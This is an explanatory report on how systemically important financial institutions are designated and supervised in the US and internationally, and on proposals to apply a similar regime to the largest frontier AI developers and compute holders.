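# Systemically Important Financial Institution Designation as a Model for Supervising Frontier AI Developers

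## How financial firms are designated and what designation requires

Some investors and scholars propose that governments designate the largest AI developers, or the largest holders of the computing power AI runs on, as systemically important and supervise them more strictly than other companies. They take the model from finance. Since the 2008 crisis, authorities have designated individual banks and insurers as systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs), firms whose distress or failure could threaten the wider financial system.

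Designation is the formal decision to name a firm as systemically important, and the case for it rests on how financial firms fail. When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, its owners and creditors lose money and its competitors take over its customers. The failure of a large financial firm can cause other firms to fail. Such a firm typically borrows for days or weeks and invests for years, so it depends on lenders to keep renewing their loans. A lender who suspects trouble does best to get out early, since the money may run out before everyone is repaid, so a run can start even among lenders who think the firm is probably sound. To repay them, the firm has to sell assets quickly. These fire sales lower prices for everyone who holds the same assets, including firms that never dealt with the first one. Firms that lent to it or bought protection from it also take a direct loss.

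All of this happened in September 2008. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing, filed for bankruptcy on September 15. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share, and investors began pulling their money out of similar funds. American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not raise the cash collateral those banks were entitled to demand. On September 16, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) names both companies among the nonbank firms whose distress deepened the crisis, and lists inadequate regulation of financial firms among the concerns behind the law that followed.

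The loan was meant to protect the banks on the other side of AIG's contracts, and it did, but rescues also create what economists call moral hazard. Lenders who expect the government to step in have little reason to charge a risky firm more or to look hard at what it is doing, so the firm can take bigger risks at other people's expense. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors that writes international standards, argues in its rulebook chapter *Global systemically important banks* that expected rescues weaken market discipline, distort competition and make future distress more likely, so their full cost exceeds what taxpayers spend on any one rescue. The committee adds that there would be reason to intervene even if nobody expected a bailout, because a bank that maximises its own profit ignores the damage its failure would do to everybody else.

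### Designation by vote: nonbank companies in the United States

Congress responded to the problem of firms like AIG with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Ten of its fifteen members vote: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight federal financial regulators; and an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. FSOC's main power, under section 113 of the Act, is to place individual nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision; it does not regulate firms itself. A nonbank financial company is a firm that engages predominantly in financial activities but is not a bank, a definition that excludes AI companies. Certain large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, come under heightened regulation automatically.

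The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies*, where section 113 is codified, gives FSOC two alternative grounds for designation. FSOC may find that "material financial distress" at the company could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States, or that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could do so, even if the company is not in distress. The distress standard would fit an insurer whose collapse would force it to sell large amounts of bonds quickly. The activities standard would fit a healthy firm so dominant in a market that its ordinary conduct could unsettle the rest of that market.

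FSOC must then weigh eleven factors. Some concern how easily the firm could fail, including its leverage (how much it borrows relative to its owners' funds), its off-balance-sheet exposures and its reliance on short-term funding. Others concern who would be harmed if it did, including its dealings with other large financial companies and its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and state and local governments. Its importance as a source of credit for low-income, minority and underserved communities is a separate factor. FSOC also considers the size and mix of the firm's activities, the financial assets it holds, whether it owns those assets or manages them for clients, and whether another authority already supervises it. Finally, FSOC may consider any other risk-related factor it deems appropriate. Congress set no weights or numerical thresholds for these factors, so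 two councils could reasonably reach different decisions about the same company.

The procedure has several steps, and a company can resist at most of them.

1. FSOC makes a preliminary evaluation. By law it must use information that is public or that a member agency already holds before it asks the company for more, and any request goes through the Office of Financial Research, a data and research office within the Treasury.
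2. If that evaluation gives grounds for concern, the members may vote to open a second and more detailed stage.
3. FSOC notifies the company that it proposes a designation. The company then has a limited time to ask for a hearing before FSOC and present evidence against it.
4. FSOC takes the final vote. Designation needs at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, which is seven out of ten when every seat has an occupant, and the Treasury Secretary must be among them. The other nine cannot outvote the Secretary.
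5. FSOC reviews each designation at least once a year and rescinds it if the company no longer meets the standards.

Under the U.S. Code, a company also has thirty days after the final decision to sue in federal district court to challenge it. The judge considers only whether FSOC acted in an arbitrary and capricious way, which is in principle a deferential test.

The Congressional Research Service notes that letting firms exit designation gives them a reason to become less dangerous. The exits also let new council members rescind a designation when nothing about the firm has changed. FSOC has designated four nonbank companies under section 113, and none of them is still designated. It can also designate payment, clearing and settlement systems, which the Act calls financial market utilities. By contrast, eight of these have kept their designation continuously since 2012, under risk-management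 standards set by the regulator responsible for each.

### Designation by score: the largest international banks

Designation of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) starts with a numerical score. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a list of these banks since 2011 and updates it each November, using a method that the Basel Committee designed. Supervisors first assemble a sample to represent the world banking system, consisting of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, any bank on the previous year's list, and any others that national supervisors add. They then score each bank in five equally weighted categories.

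| Category | What supervisors measure | Why it matters if the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly replace its activities |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | More authorities have to coordinate, and the damage spreads further |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities with other financial firms; securities outstanding | Distress travels along the contracts |
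| Substitutability | Assets held in custody, payments, underwriting, trading volume | Customers struggle to find the same service elsewhere |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | Winding the bank down takes longer and costs more |

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the sample total and multiply by 10,000. The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. Supervisors then average the indicators within each category. The substitutability category has slightly uneven weights and is capped at 500 points, because the Committee found that it raised the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody more than intended. The overall score is the simple average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole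 basis point.

A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Basel Committee sorts G-SIBs by score into buckets 100 points wide, each with a capital surcharge, which is extra loss-absorbing funding from shareholders. The Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* gives the surcharges as percentages of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans and investments more heavily than safe ones. The FSB published its latest list of G-SIBs on November 25, 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) gives the number of banks in each bucket, and 中国侨网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布，5家国有大行组别不变* (2026) names most of the banks.

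| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
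| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, among them Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

Suppose a hypothetical bank accounts for 3 percent of the sample in size, 2.5 percent in cross-jurisdictional activity, 4 percent in interconnectedness, 2 percent in substitutability and 1.5 percent in complexity. The average of these figures is 2.6 percent, or 260 basis points, which puts the bank in bucket 2 with a surcharge of 1.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the surcharge is $15 billion.

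The rule requires the bank to have $15 billion more of its funding in common equity than ordinary capital rules require. Common equity belongs to shareholders and shrinks when the bank makes losses. The bank keeps the money and can lend it out like any other funds.

A small change in a bank's score can move it into a different bucket and sharply change its surcharge. If the same bank cuts its interconnectedness from 4 percent of the sample to 2.5 percent, its score falls to exactly 230, and it stays in bucket 2 with the same surcharge. At 2.4 percent, its score is 228 and the surcharge drops by $5 billion. A bank near a threshold therefore has a strong reason to trim its figures just when they are measured, and it knows when that will be because most of the data are year-end snapshots. Supervisors call this window-dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against it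 on October 16, together with a consultation on a review of the whole method.

The Committee deliberately keeps the top bucket empty. Moving from bucket 4 to bucket 5 would raise a bank's surcharge by one percentage point, twice the step between the lower buckets. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need $10 billion more capital. If a bank reached bucket 5, the Committee would add a bucket 6 at 4.5 percent, so that even the largest bank always has a reason not to become more systemically important.

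A bank's score is relative to those of the other banks in the sample. Setting aside the cap, the scores sum to 10,000, so if every bank doubled in size, no score would change, even though the system as a whole would have twice as much to lose. Because scores are relative, they also depend on exchange rates. Supervisors convert all amounts into euros, so a strong dollar raises the scores of American banks even if their business hasn't changed.

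The Committee also chose to score only how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a careful bank and a reckless one with the same footprint get the same score. In the United States, whether to consider the likelihood of failure when designating nonbanks is unsettled. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a March 2026 FSOC proposal would have the council assess the likelihood of distress before designating any firm.

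Supervisors can override the calculated result, though the Committee expects them to do so only in rare cases. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification for seeking a lower surcharge for one of its own banks than for seeking a higher one. The reverse applies to authorities in other countries.

The process is slow, and only two banks changed buckets in 2026. According to *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026), BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2 percent and Mitsubishi UFJ's will fall to 1 percent. Increases take effect in the second January after publication, so BNP Paribas has until the start of 2028 to meet a requirement based on its business around the end of 2025. Reductions apply immediately unless the national authority delays them.

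The Basel figures are minimums, and the United States goes beyond them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an American bank holding company becomes a G-SIB at the same 130 basis points. The Federal Reserve then runs a second calculation, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, and applies whichever surcharge is higher. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap between the US and Basel surcharges was the widest on record by December 2026. Six American banks face the higher US surcharge. Pending Federal Reserve reforms could narrow the gap.

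### What a designated firm has to do

The FSB cannot compel banks to act, so national authorities impose the requirements. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out four kinds: the capital surcharge, total loss-absorbing capacity, planning for an orderly failure, and stricter expectations from supervisors. The Federal Reserve writes the standards for nonbanks that FSOC designates and examines those firms, while FSOC can only recommend standards. Sullivan & Cromwell list the burdens that FSOC would have to count as costs under its proposal: higher capital, liquidity requirements, capital planning, stress tests, and supervision and examination. Designated nonbanks also help fund FSOC and its research office through a levy they share with the largest bank holding companies.

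Capital protects a firm against failure itself. The more of a firm's funding comes from shareholders, the larger the loss it can absorb before its creditors lose money. A G-SIB that falls short of its surcharge keeps its licence, but it must agree a plan with its supervisor to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on its dividends until the capital is rebuilt.

G-SIBs must meet a total loss-absorbing capacity requirement, which matters once the surcharge has failed to save the bank. Besides its capital, the bank must have enough long-term debt outstanding for the authorities to write off or turn into shares when it fails. Investors who bought that debt then pay to recapitalize the bank, whereas governments paid in 2008.

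Liquidity rules address runs and fire sales. A solvent firm can still collapse if its lenders withdraw their money faster than it can turn assets into cash, so supervisors require it to hold cash and securities that it can sell quickly without moving the price. The FSB does not list liquidity among its extra requirements for G-SIBs because the general Basel rules for international banks already cover it. For a designated nonbank, a liquidity requirement would be a new obligation. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve or the firm itself estimates how a severe recession or market crash would affect the firm's capital. Stress tests address shocks that hit many firms at once, when a capital ratio that looked comfortable in good years proves too low and nobody else has money to spare.

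A resolution plan, or living will, explains how to wind the firm down without a public rescue or the disorder that followed Lehman's bankruptcy. For G-SIBs, the plan covers the whole group across borders, and senior regulators from the countries concerned meet in a crisis management group to review whether it would work. The plan also affects moral hazard, because lenders know that a government with no workable way to let a firm fail will probably rescue it.

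Examiners and the stricter supervisory expectations address risks that build up out of sight. The FSB's list covers risk management, internal controls, governance and the ability to aggregate risk data. Aggregation matters because a bank with hundreds of subsidiaries will not know how much it could lose when a trading partner is failing unless it can add up what that partner owes it. Regulators use the term "prudential supervision" for this continuing oversight of a firm's soundness, as opposed to approval of its individual products.

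A long-standing worry is that designation increases the moral hazard it is meant to reduce, because investors may treat an official list of firms whose failure would be intolerable as a list of firms the government will save. Congress told FSOC to counter this expectation among shareholders, creditors and trading partners. FSOC's 2026 proposal would count a lower cost of capital as a possible benefit to a designated firm, on the theory that supervision makes the firm safer, and would count the loss of any implicit "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit to the economy. But a lower interest rate is hard to interpret, because lenders who accept it may think the firm has become safer or may expect the Treasury to rescue it. Loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans can dispel the expectation of a rescue only if investors believe that the authorities would use them in a crisis.

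## How designations have been challenged, removed and tested

The four nonbank companies that FSOC designated had all left Federal Reserve supervision by October 2018. GE Capital sold most of the business that had worried regulators. MetLife won in court. FSOC voted to release AIG and Prudential on evidence that outsiders still can't fully check. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, and some are one day later than FSOC's vote.

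| Company | Business | Designated | Released | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurer | July 9, 2013 | September 29, 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | Lender | July 9, 2013 | June 29, 2016 | FSOC vote, after the company shrank |
| Prudential Financial | Insurer | September 20, 2013 | October 17, 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Insurer | December 19, 2014 | March 30, 2016 | Court ruling |

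### Release by vote: GE Capital, AIG and Prudential

GE Capital, the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric (GE), was the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States. Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors, and money market funds held a lot of GE Capital's. FSOC feared that if GE Capital missed its payments, investors would pull out of these funds, as they had after Lehman's failure, and banks that borrow in the same markets would lose funding too.

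Three years later, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) published its reasons for ending the designation, with figures showing how much the company had scaled back.

| GE Capital | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper outstanding | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of the US commercial paper market | 3.3% | Under 0.1% |
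| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |

The company had disposed of about $272 billion of assets and cut its total assets by more than half. It no longer lent to American consumers or small businesses, and no money market fund held its commercial paper at the end of 2015.

Supporters of designation treat GE Capital's release as a sign that the system works. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, quoted in *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*, called designation a "two-way process". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016) that the release proved the Dodd-Frank Act was working as designed.

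It is harder to show that designation caused the retreat. GE gave investors four reasons: conditions had changed for large lenders that depend on market funding, earlier deals suggested that some assets were worth more to other owners, it was a good time to sell, and GE wanted its finance business to serve its industrial one. Designation wasn't among them, although it may have been one of the changed conditions. GE Capital also began meeting FSOC members' staff in early 2015 to discuss how its plans would affect the risks it posed. Designation probably hastened a retreat that GE had other reasons to make, but one company's experience isn't enough to be sure.

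Some of the risk also moved elsewhere. The largest disposal created Synchrony, a separate consumer lender with $87 billion of assets. GE took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's remaining debt, which protects lenders unless GE gets into trouble at the same time.

The case for releasing the two insurers, AIG and Prudential, is weaker. FSOC blacked out much of its published reasoning, and the Congressional Research Service found the remaining evidence less clear-cut than for GE Capital. Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation. Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury Secretary at the time of both releases, said in 2019 that designation had encouraged all these companies to reduce their risks, but the public record doesn't establish that, at least for Prudential.

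The record also does not show how well the requirements work on a nonbank. The Federal Reserve never finished its stricter standards for designated insurers, partly because it struggled to adapt rules written for banks. It issued an order for GE Capital only in July 2015, less than a year before the company's designation ended.

### MetLife's challenge in court

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), federal district judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation nearly three years after FSOC told the insurer, in July 2013, that it was under consideration. Staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it before the council voted 9–1 to designate it in December 2014. S. Roy Woodall, FSOC's independent insurance expert, dissented. According to MetLife's brief, he complained that the analysis of forced asset sales used "implausible,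 contrived scenarios".

FSOC had argued that MetLife's distress could spread in two ways. Firms and investors with claims on MetLife could suffer losses, including the holders of $30.6 billion of securities backed by funding agreements (contracts under which an insurer takes in money and promises a return). MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, disrupting the markets for them. FSOC added that existing regulators couldn't prevent either outcome and that MetLife's complexity would slow any attempt to wind it down.

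MetLife first argued that it was not eligible for designation. FSOC can designate a company only if at least 85 percent of its revenues or assets are financial, and MetLife said its foreign insurance business, which held more than 30 percent of its assets, didn't count as financial. Judge Collyer rejected this argument, but she found three faults in how FSOC had reached its decision.

**Likelihood of distress.** In its 2012 guidance, FSOC sorted its criteria into six categories and said that three of them (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny) would help it assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. When it designated MetLife, it used all six only to assess how the company's distress would affect others. The government replied that the weaknesses that make a firm vulnerable also make its distress spread, and that FSOC had never promised to estimate the probability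 of distress. Its lawyer said at the hearing that such a test would be "unduly high and falsely precise". Judge Collyer held that an agency may change its policy if it admits the change and explains it, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.

**Size of the losses.** FSOC's guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. For MetLife, FSOC added up what others stood to lose before counting collateral, but did not estimate what they would actually lose. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral. FSOC answered that creditors would sell the collateral, so the danger would shift from direct losses to falling asset prices. That is a reasonable account of how a fire sale works, but FSOC did not estimate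 how far prices would fall either.

FSOC refused to weigh what designation would cost MetLife. It argued that Congress had required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act but not for designation, and that a company's costs are irrelevant to whether its distress threatens the economy. Judge Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that a regulator told to act where "appropriate" could not ignore costs. She reasoned that cost falls under the Act's catch-all for other appropriate "risk-related" factors, because billions of dollars in new expenses could make MetLife more likely to fail.

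The ruling on costs is the most open to dispute. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which supported FSOC on appeal, pointed out that FSOC cannot know the costs when it votes because the Federal Reserve sets the standards after designation. But FSOC had assumed the standards would have benefits, which it also couldn't know before they were written.

FSOC's own guidance required it to consider a company's vulnerability, but FSOC could remove that requirement by openly rewriting the guidance. The requirement to consider costs is harder to remove because Collyer derived it from the Act. She did not hold that the Act also requires an estimate of how likely a company is to fail, and she did not find that MetLife was safe.

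No higher court ruled on the district judge's decision in the MetLife case. FSOC appealed, and the appeals court heard argument in October 2016. After the change of president in January 2017, the court put the case on hold while the Treasury reviewed the designation process, according to Regulation Tomorrow. In January 2018 the two sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. Mnuchin told Insurance Journal (2018) that a majority of FSOC's voting members had recommended the settlement. In American Banker's *FSOC gives up effort to designate MetLife as SIFI*, MetLife said both sides would also ask the district court to vacate the part of its opinion on costs.

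### Four versions of the guidance

FSOC has changed its approach to designation with each change of administration since the MetLife ruling. The dispute is over how much FSOC must establish before it can designate a company, and whether it should first try an activities-based approach, which deals with a risky practice across all the firms that engage in it, normally through the regulators that already oversee them. Under that approach, if many funds promised daily withdrawals while holding assets that take weeks to sell, FSOC would ask the funds' regulator to change the withdrawal rule before it considered designating the largest fund.

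| Guidance | Likelihood of distress | Cost-benefit analysis | Activities-based approach | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Three categories assess vulnerability | Not required | No priority | Significant damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Assessed | Required | Comes first; designation is a last resort | Severe damage to the economy |
| 2023 | Not required | Not required | No priority; depends on the risk | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy |
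| 2026 proposal | Assessed as part of the benefits | Required | Comes first; designation only if it falls short | Severe damage to the economy |

FSOC's members voted unanimously for the 2026 proposal on March 25. In its minutes, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026) describes another new step. After a preliminary evaluation, and before going any further, the council would identify what the company or its regulators could do to deal with the threat. A company could then make the kind of changes GE Capital made, but without first being designated.

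Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, agreed that the bar for designation should be very high. Travis Hill, who heads the agency that insures bank deposits, doubted that requirements written for large banks would work for very different businesses, and argued that designation picks winners and losers. The securities regulator Paul Atkins called the power to designate firms ill-advised, though only Congress can repeal it. Jonathan Gould, the regulator of national banks, had helped MetLife resist designation in 2014 and called the government's conduct at the time an egregious abuse of power.

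Nobody on the council spoke against the proposal at the meeting. Lise Kruse, a state banking regulator without a vote, came closest to a reservation when she said that the public comments would help show whether FSOC had balanced flexibility and predictability. FSOC itself made the opposing case in 2023, when it dropped the 2019 tests as "unwarranted hurdles to designation". The Congressional Research Service adds that regulators have adopted almost no activities-based rules against systemic risk since 2019, and that FSOC can only recommend such rules. It has used its formal power to do so once, for money market funds in 2012. A council that must try the activities-based approach first may therefore be left waiting for rules that other agencies never adopt.

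The likelihood test raises a different problem, because large firms fail too rarely for anyone to measure a firm's chance of failing accurately, and that chance can rise much faster than FSOC can act. MetLife's designation took 17 months from the first notice to the final vote. Supporters of the 2026 proposal are right that a cost-benefit analysis needs this number. Suppose a firm's failure would do $500 billion of damage, and supervision would halve its yearly chance of failing. If that chance is 1 in 100, the expected benefit is $2.5 billion a year; if it is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is $250 million.

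On July 15, staff briefed FSOC members on the public comments, and the council was still working toward a final version of the proposal, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which describes the September 29 meeting, mentions no vote on the proposal. The 2023 guidance remains in force until FSOC adopts a replacement.

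The easier rules of 2023 produced no designations either. FSOC has a committee that handles designations, and its charter requires quarterly meetings. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026) found that this committee did not meet during the audit period, December 2019 to July 2024. FSOC explained that no company had been identified or selected for designation, and that two other committees met regularly and were watching for threats. The auditors accepted this explanation, found no fault with how FSOC was carrying out its duties under section 113, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

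The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether FSOC saw no dangerous firms or had lost interest in designating any. The Congressional Research Service leans toward a political explanation. Four firms, three of them insurers, could credibly complain of being singled out, and insurers could present designation as a federal takeover of an industry that Congress had left to the states. There is no public record of FSOC starting the designation process for any company since 2014, although the largest nonbanks have generally grown since 2018.

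### The bank regime in 2023

Banks can't escape designation as easily, since the G-SIB list is based mainly on a score. The bank failures of March 2023 tested whether the score identifies the right banks and whether the extra requirements make it possible for governments to let those banks fail.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets, far below the G-SIB threshold. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to technology companies that heard the same news at the same time. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. On March 12 the government invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk and protected every depositor, including the uninsured.

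The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank shows that officials were unwilling to risk a wider crisis, but it doesn't prove that the bank was systemically important, because they may have overestimated the danger. The G-SIB score measures a bank's own size and activities, but officials worried that customers of other banks with similar bond losses and uninsured deposits might also withdraw their money.

Credit Suisse, by contrast, had been on the G-SIB list since 2011. At the end of 2022 its common equity was about 14 percent of its risk-weighted assets, well above the requirement. But its clients had lost patience after years of scandals and losses, and they withdrew more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. On March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's potential losses, and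 the central bank offered very large emergency loans, some of them with a state guarantee.

The FSB had evaluated its too-big-to-fail reforms two years earlier, partly by comparing systemically important banks with other banks before and after the rules. It concluded that the banks had become more resilient and easier to wind down, but that obstacles to resolution remained. The Credit Suisse case supports both findings. Its shareholders lost most of their money, holders of about 16 billion francs of its bonds lost everything, and UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it. But the authorities had a resolution plan for this situation and chose a publicly supported merger instead, leaving Switzerland with an even larger bank.

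There is also evidence of the window-dressing that the Basel Committee is trying to stop. *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) used supervisory data and found that banks in the European Union cut back their activities at year-end, more so when they stood to gain more from a lower surcharge. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) found that the largest US banks did so mainly by trimming their derivatives in the fourth quarter. A bank that shrinks at year-end and grows back in January gets the lower surcharge, even though its failure would do as much damage as before for most of the year.

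## Proposals to designate AI developers

FSOC could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic today because they would fail the Dodd-Frank Act's 85 percent test. A company passes if at least 85 percent of its annual gross revenue comes from activities that banking law classes as financial, such as lending and insurance, or if at least 85 percent of its assets relate to those activities. Both figures include subsidiaries. To pass on revenue, an AI developer with $40 billion of revenue would have to earn at least $34 billion of it from finance. MetLife also claimed to fail the 85 percent test. FSOC could recommend that bank regulators limit how far banks depend on a single AI supplier, but any resulting duties would fall on the banks.

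Congress would therefore have to pass a new law that settles what brings a company under supervision, who supervises it and what the company must do. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made an early comparison with finance in 2023. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, so regulators can't count on competition to discipline the leading developers.

Later proposals are more specific. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend rules triggered by features of a company, such as its spending, rather than features of a single model. Greg Jensen, who oversees investment at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, wants bank-style oversight for the companies with the most computing capacity for training and running AI models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) describes in detail an industry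 body that would write and enforce rules under government supervision.

| Proposal | Trigger | Supervisor | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen | More than about 5% of US or global AI compute | None named | Oversight like that of systemically important banks, without details; possibly a cap on compute |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development (an illustration) | None named | Left open, from disclosure to inspections like those of nuclear plants |
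| Thomas | A model trained with at least 10^26 operations; case-by-case designation of firms that evade the rule | An industry body under a federal agency | Safety tests before deployment, audits, compliance with the body's rules |

### Jensen's 5 percent threshold

Jensen made his proposal in a September 2026 interview with The Information, a technology news outlet. His page on Bridgewater's website, *Greg Jensen*, summarizes it as regulating the largest holders of compute like systemically important banks. According to 杨, in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, Jensen said the government should regulate any company with more than a certain share of US or global compute, giving 5 percent as an example. He also said that any AI model entering the American market should have to meet regulatory standards, whatever its developer's share of compute.

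Jensen said a cap on how much compute one company may hold would be acceptable, and compared it to position limits, which stop a single trader from holding too many contracts in some financial markets. Such a cap would go further than the G-SIB rules, which make it more expensive for a bank to be large but do not limit its size. US law blocks a merger that would give one financial company more than 10 percent of all financial companies' liabilities, but a company can exceed that level by growing on its own.

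The most concrete duty Bridgewater proposes is regular government interviews with employees of AI laboratories, which would be separate from the threshold. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* reports that officials would ask about the risks of new models and what the laboratories are doing about them. Bank examiners also question staff, but they can check the answers against the bank's records. What officials learn from interviews alone would depend on how much employees know and how freely they can speak.

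A compute threshold looks simpler than FSOC's eleven factors. A company is over the line or it isn't, and since shares add up to 100 percent, no more than 19 companies could own over 5 percent each. But the law would have to define "control", and the accounts of Jensen's proposal speak of companies that have, hold or control compute without distinguishing them. Suppose four hypothetical companies have these shares of US compute:

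| Company | Owns | Rents out | Rents from others | Uses | Over 5% by ownership | Over 5% by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 18% | 14% | 0% | 4% | Yes | No |
| Technology group with an AI laboratory | 12% | 3% | 0% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Large AI laboratory | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% | No | Yes |
| Small AI laboratory | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | No | No |

In the example, an ownership test would leave out the large laboratory, which uses more compute than any other company, while a test based on use would leave out the cloud provider, which decides who gets 14 percent of the country's capacity. This matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their compute from cloud companies. Ownership is the better measure if the concern is concentrated economic power, and use is better if the concern is what a laboratory might build. According to Hedgeweek, Jensen warned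 that a few companies could soon control a large part of the world's compute, which is closer to the concern about economic power. Congress could cover a company that meets either test, but it would then count the same chips twice.

Designation could also depend on whether a company's share of compute is measured against the US or the global total. If the United States had 70 percent of the world's capacity, a company with 4 percent of the global total, all of it in the United States, would have 5.7 percent of the US total. It would exceed the threshold only on the US measure.

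Compute shares also have some of the weaknesses of G-SIB scores. If every company doubled its compute, none would newly cross the 5 percent threshold, although each could train a more capable model than before. A laboratory could fall below the threshold while growing if its rivals grew faster. If supervisors measured use on a fixed date, a laboratory could let short rental contracts lapse just before it, much as banks trim their derivatives at year-end, although it could not shed a data center it owned as easily.

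Bridgewater has a financial interest in the outcome. Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 东方财富网's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026). The firm has informally discussed its AI proposals, including a 35 percent tax on AI usage, with policymakers from both parties. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that observers think smoother adoption of AI could benefit Bridgewater's investments in the sector, and that the firm acknowledges it would be subject to its own proposed taxes and regulations.

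It is unclear whether this interest would lead Bridgewater to favor stricter or looser rules. In July, Reuters reported that Jensen and his fellow chief investment officers had warned clients that regulation could destabilize investment in AI by making returns lower or harder to predict. Stricter rules could therefore cost Bridgewater money. Its interests would matter most in the definition of control, since an ownership test would apply mainly to cloud companies and could exempt laboratories that rent computing power.

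### Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating companies because they think rules tied to particular models go out of date too quickly. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the generation after GPT-4. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computing time when answering questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it.

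Training compute is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a legislature would have to decide whether that computing counts. It would also have to decide whether the law covers a successor that a covered model designs and that needs less compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

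Lawmakers could regulate any model that shows dangerous capabilities, regardless of compute. However, the public currently depends on developers to find out what their models can do, and this approach would give developers a reason to skip tests that could subject them to regulation.

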